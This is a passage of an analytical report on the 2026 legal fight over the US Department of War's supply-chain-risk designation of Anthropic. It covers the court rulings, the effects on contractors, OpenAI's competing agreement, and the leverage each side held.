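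The Act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but allows these to be delayed if the need is urgent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the department had not followed the required procedure but called this a harmless error, meaning it did not affect the outcome. The majority found no violation of the constitutional right to due process because Anthropic received prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards. The judges also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

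Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition. This must be a slip for "did not", because the majority held that it did. Her remarks at the hearing in May also support that reading. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026) reports that she called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she said she saw no evidence of maliciousness.

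| | California ruling, 27 August | D.C. Circuit ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Punishment for speech | Yes | No |
| Due process | Violated | Satisfied |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

### What remains in force

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the other law, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode. But on the constitutional claims, the two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same events.

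Both rulings apply, so the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It cannot rely on the section 3252 designation or stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. Civilian agencies cannot carry out the president's order, but Lin's order doesn't require any agency to buy from Anthropic. A contractor that builds radar software for the air force and billing software for hospitals might therefore have to keep Claude out of the radar project but could continue using it for the billing software.

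On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says that the secretary skipped the required notice, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation. In one of those decisions, issued in August, five weeks before the panel ruled, the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that case, and it would be odd if an American supplier were entitled to less notice than Hesai.

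Supporters of a rehearing include former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers any supplier who restricts a product, though appeals courts grant very few such petitions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

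### Contractors and the progress of the removal

Contractors felt the effects before either court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. One partner, paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. For example, it was unclear whether a program that schedules aircraft repairs had to be removed if an engineer had used Claude to write part of it in 2025.

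Mondaq advises that, after the D.C. Circuit's decision, contractors do not have to remove Claude or certify its absence until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The department had asked some contractors for such certificates earlier in the year. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts as well as disrupting their work. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that had supported Anthropic in court, also stresses the uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

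It is hard to establish how much of Claude the department has removed. The 180 days from the March order ran out on 1 September, but Mondaq gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all work with Anthropic. The Associated Press reports that removal began earlier in the year. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. None of these accounts gives the number of systems that still run Claude.

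The order suggests that Claude was difficult to replace. The department called the danger urgent enough to act without notice, yet gave itself six months to replace Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying it during that time. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction. A more charitable explanation is that the department had built Claude into work it could not interrupt during a war. If so, this is an example of high switching costs.

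### What other developers accepted

Hegseth's January order applied to every developer, so any developer that signed a new AI contract with the department afterwards presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. OpenAI announced an agreement at the end of February, within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. It said the agreement allowed all lawful purposes but contained limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the weapons limit applied where law or department policy already required human control.

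The difference from Anthropic's position matters if the department's policy changes. Suppose the department decides in 2028 that a drone may choose its own targets at sea. A clause that refers to department policy would then permit this use, while a clause that explicitly bans autonomous killing would still forbid it, and the department would have to ask the developer to change the clause.

OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department. Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. Anthropic had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his view should be discounted somewhat. But a technical layer, if it worked, could detect forbidden uses, which Anthropic's contract could not.

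### Whether a supplier may keep a veto

The department objected to letting a company set the limits on how the military uses AI. Voters can replace a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. This objection does not depend on the department wanting to do what Anthropic forbids. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

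Such limits can also be ambiguous. If forty drones approach a ship and a person approves the defence as a whole but not each shot, readers of the contract would disagree about whether that is autonomous warfare. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. They may have meant to offer flexibility, but a captain with ninety seconds to act can't wait for an exception. Military planners also have to prepare for the possibility that Anthropic will later decide Claude should refuse other uses.

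Anthropic's case begins with its knowledge of Claude, which it trained, tested and judged unable to choose safely whom to kill. A manufacturer that knows its brakes fail on ice is right to refuse to sell them for use in the Arctic, even if the buyer is a government and the sale is legal. Requiring that use be lawful also protects people less than it seems to. An agency may legally buy some data about Americans that was harmless when nobody had time to read it all. A model that can read all of it could make the same purchase harmful, possibly years before Congress reacts. The department had also agreed from the start to Anthropic's restrictions on these uses.

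Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than the dispute suggests. If a military cannot accept a supplier's terms, it can buy from someone else, and the supplier can refuse the sale. Anthropic had offered to help the department switch, Hegseth had said he had plenty of other suppliers, and Lin wrote that the department is free to choose. The parties could have separated through what Notice & Comment calls "ordinary procurement channels". The department reasonably worried that Claude might still reach it through subcontractors, but Lin noted that normal purchasing rules can deal with that too.

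The department added a penalty for refusing. It could defend the narrow form, keeping Claude out of military work, as a way to get a dependable supply. Telling the caterer to stop using Claude did not make military systems safer, and the government never tried to justify that demand in court.

### How much leverage each side had

The contract gave the department little power over Anthropic. It was worth $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Exclusion was a much bigger threat. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the contract's maximum annual value. Most of the department's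 leverage therefore came from its influence over other companies' purchases, and Lin's injunction removed much of that leverage within a month.

The threat of compulsion was less credible. Under the Defense Production Act, the government might have obtained Claude without the contractual restrictions, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. But removing the model's refusals would still have required retraining, and the government would have depended on unwilling engineers to do it well. Hegseth never used the Act, and his threat to use it gave Lin evidence that he did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

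Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov, so it had no quick way to hurt the department. It could withhold future versions, but the existing model would remain adequate for months. Within a year or two, though, the department would be using an outdated model or a competitor's. Anthropic also had income from other customers, whereas a smaller defence contractor that earned nearly all its income from the military would probably have signed.

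Publicity brought Anthropic support from retired officers, former judges and even employees of OpenAI and Google. It also annoyed the people Anthropic was negotiating with, and Michael listed it among the reasons for the designation. His list then helped Anthropic in California, where Lin treated it as direct evidence of retaliation, but it did not help the company in Washington.

The courts gave Anthropic an injunction 17 days after it sued, which was unusually fast compared with the software disputes between Broadcom and its customers. But the government needed only one of its two designations to stay in force. In June it also strengthened its position by formally reaffirming the designation, as MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports. This was unsurprising, because the department was reviewing its own decision while defending it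 in court.

A new model, Mythos, may have given Anthropic more leverage than either lawsuit. On 7 April the company announced that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity work, after briefing senior officials from several agencies. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible cooperation with the White House. News reports around that time said that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War, which had ordered its staff six weeks earlier to remove every Anthropic product.
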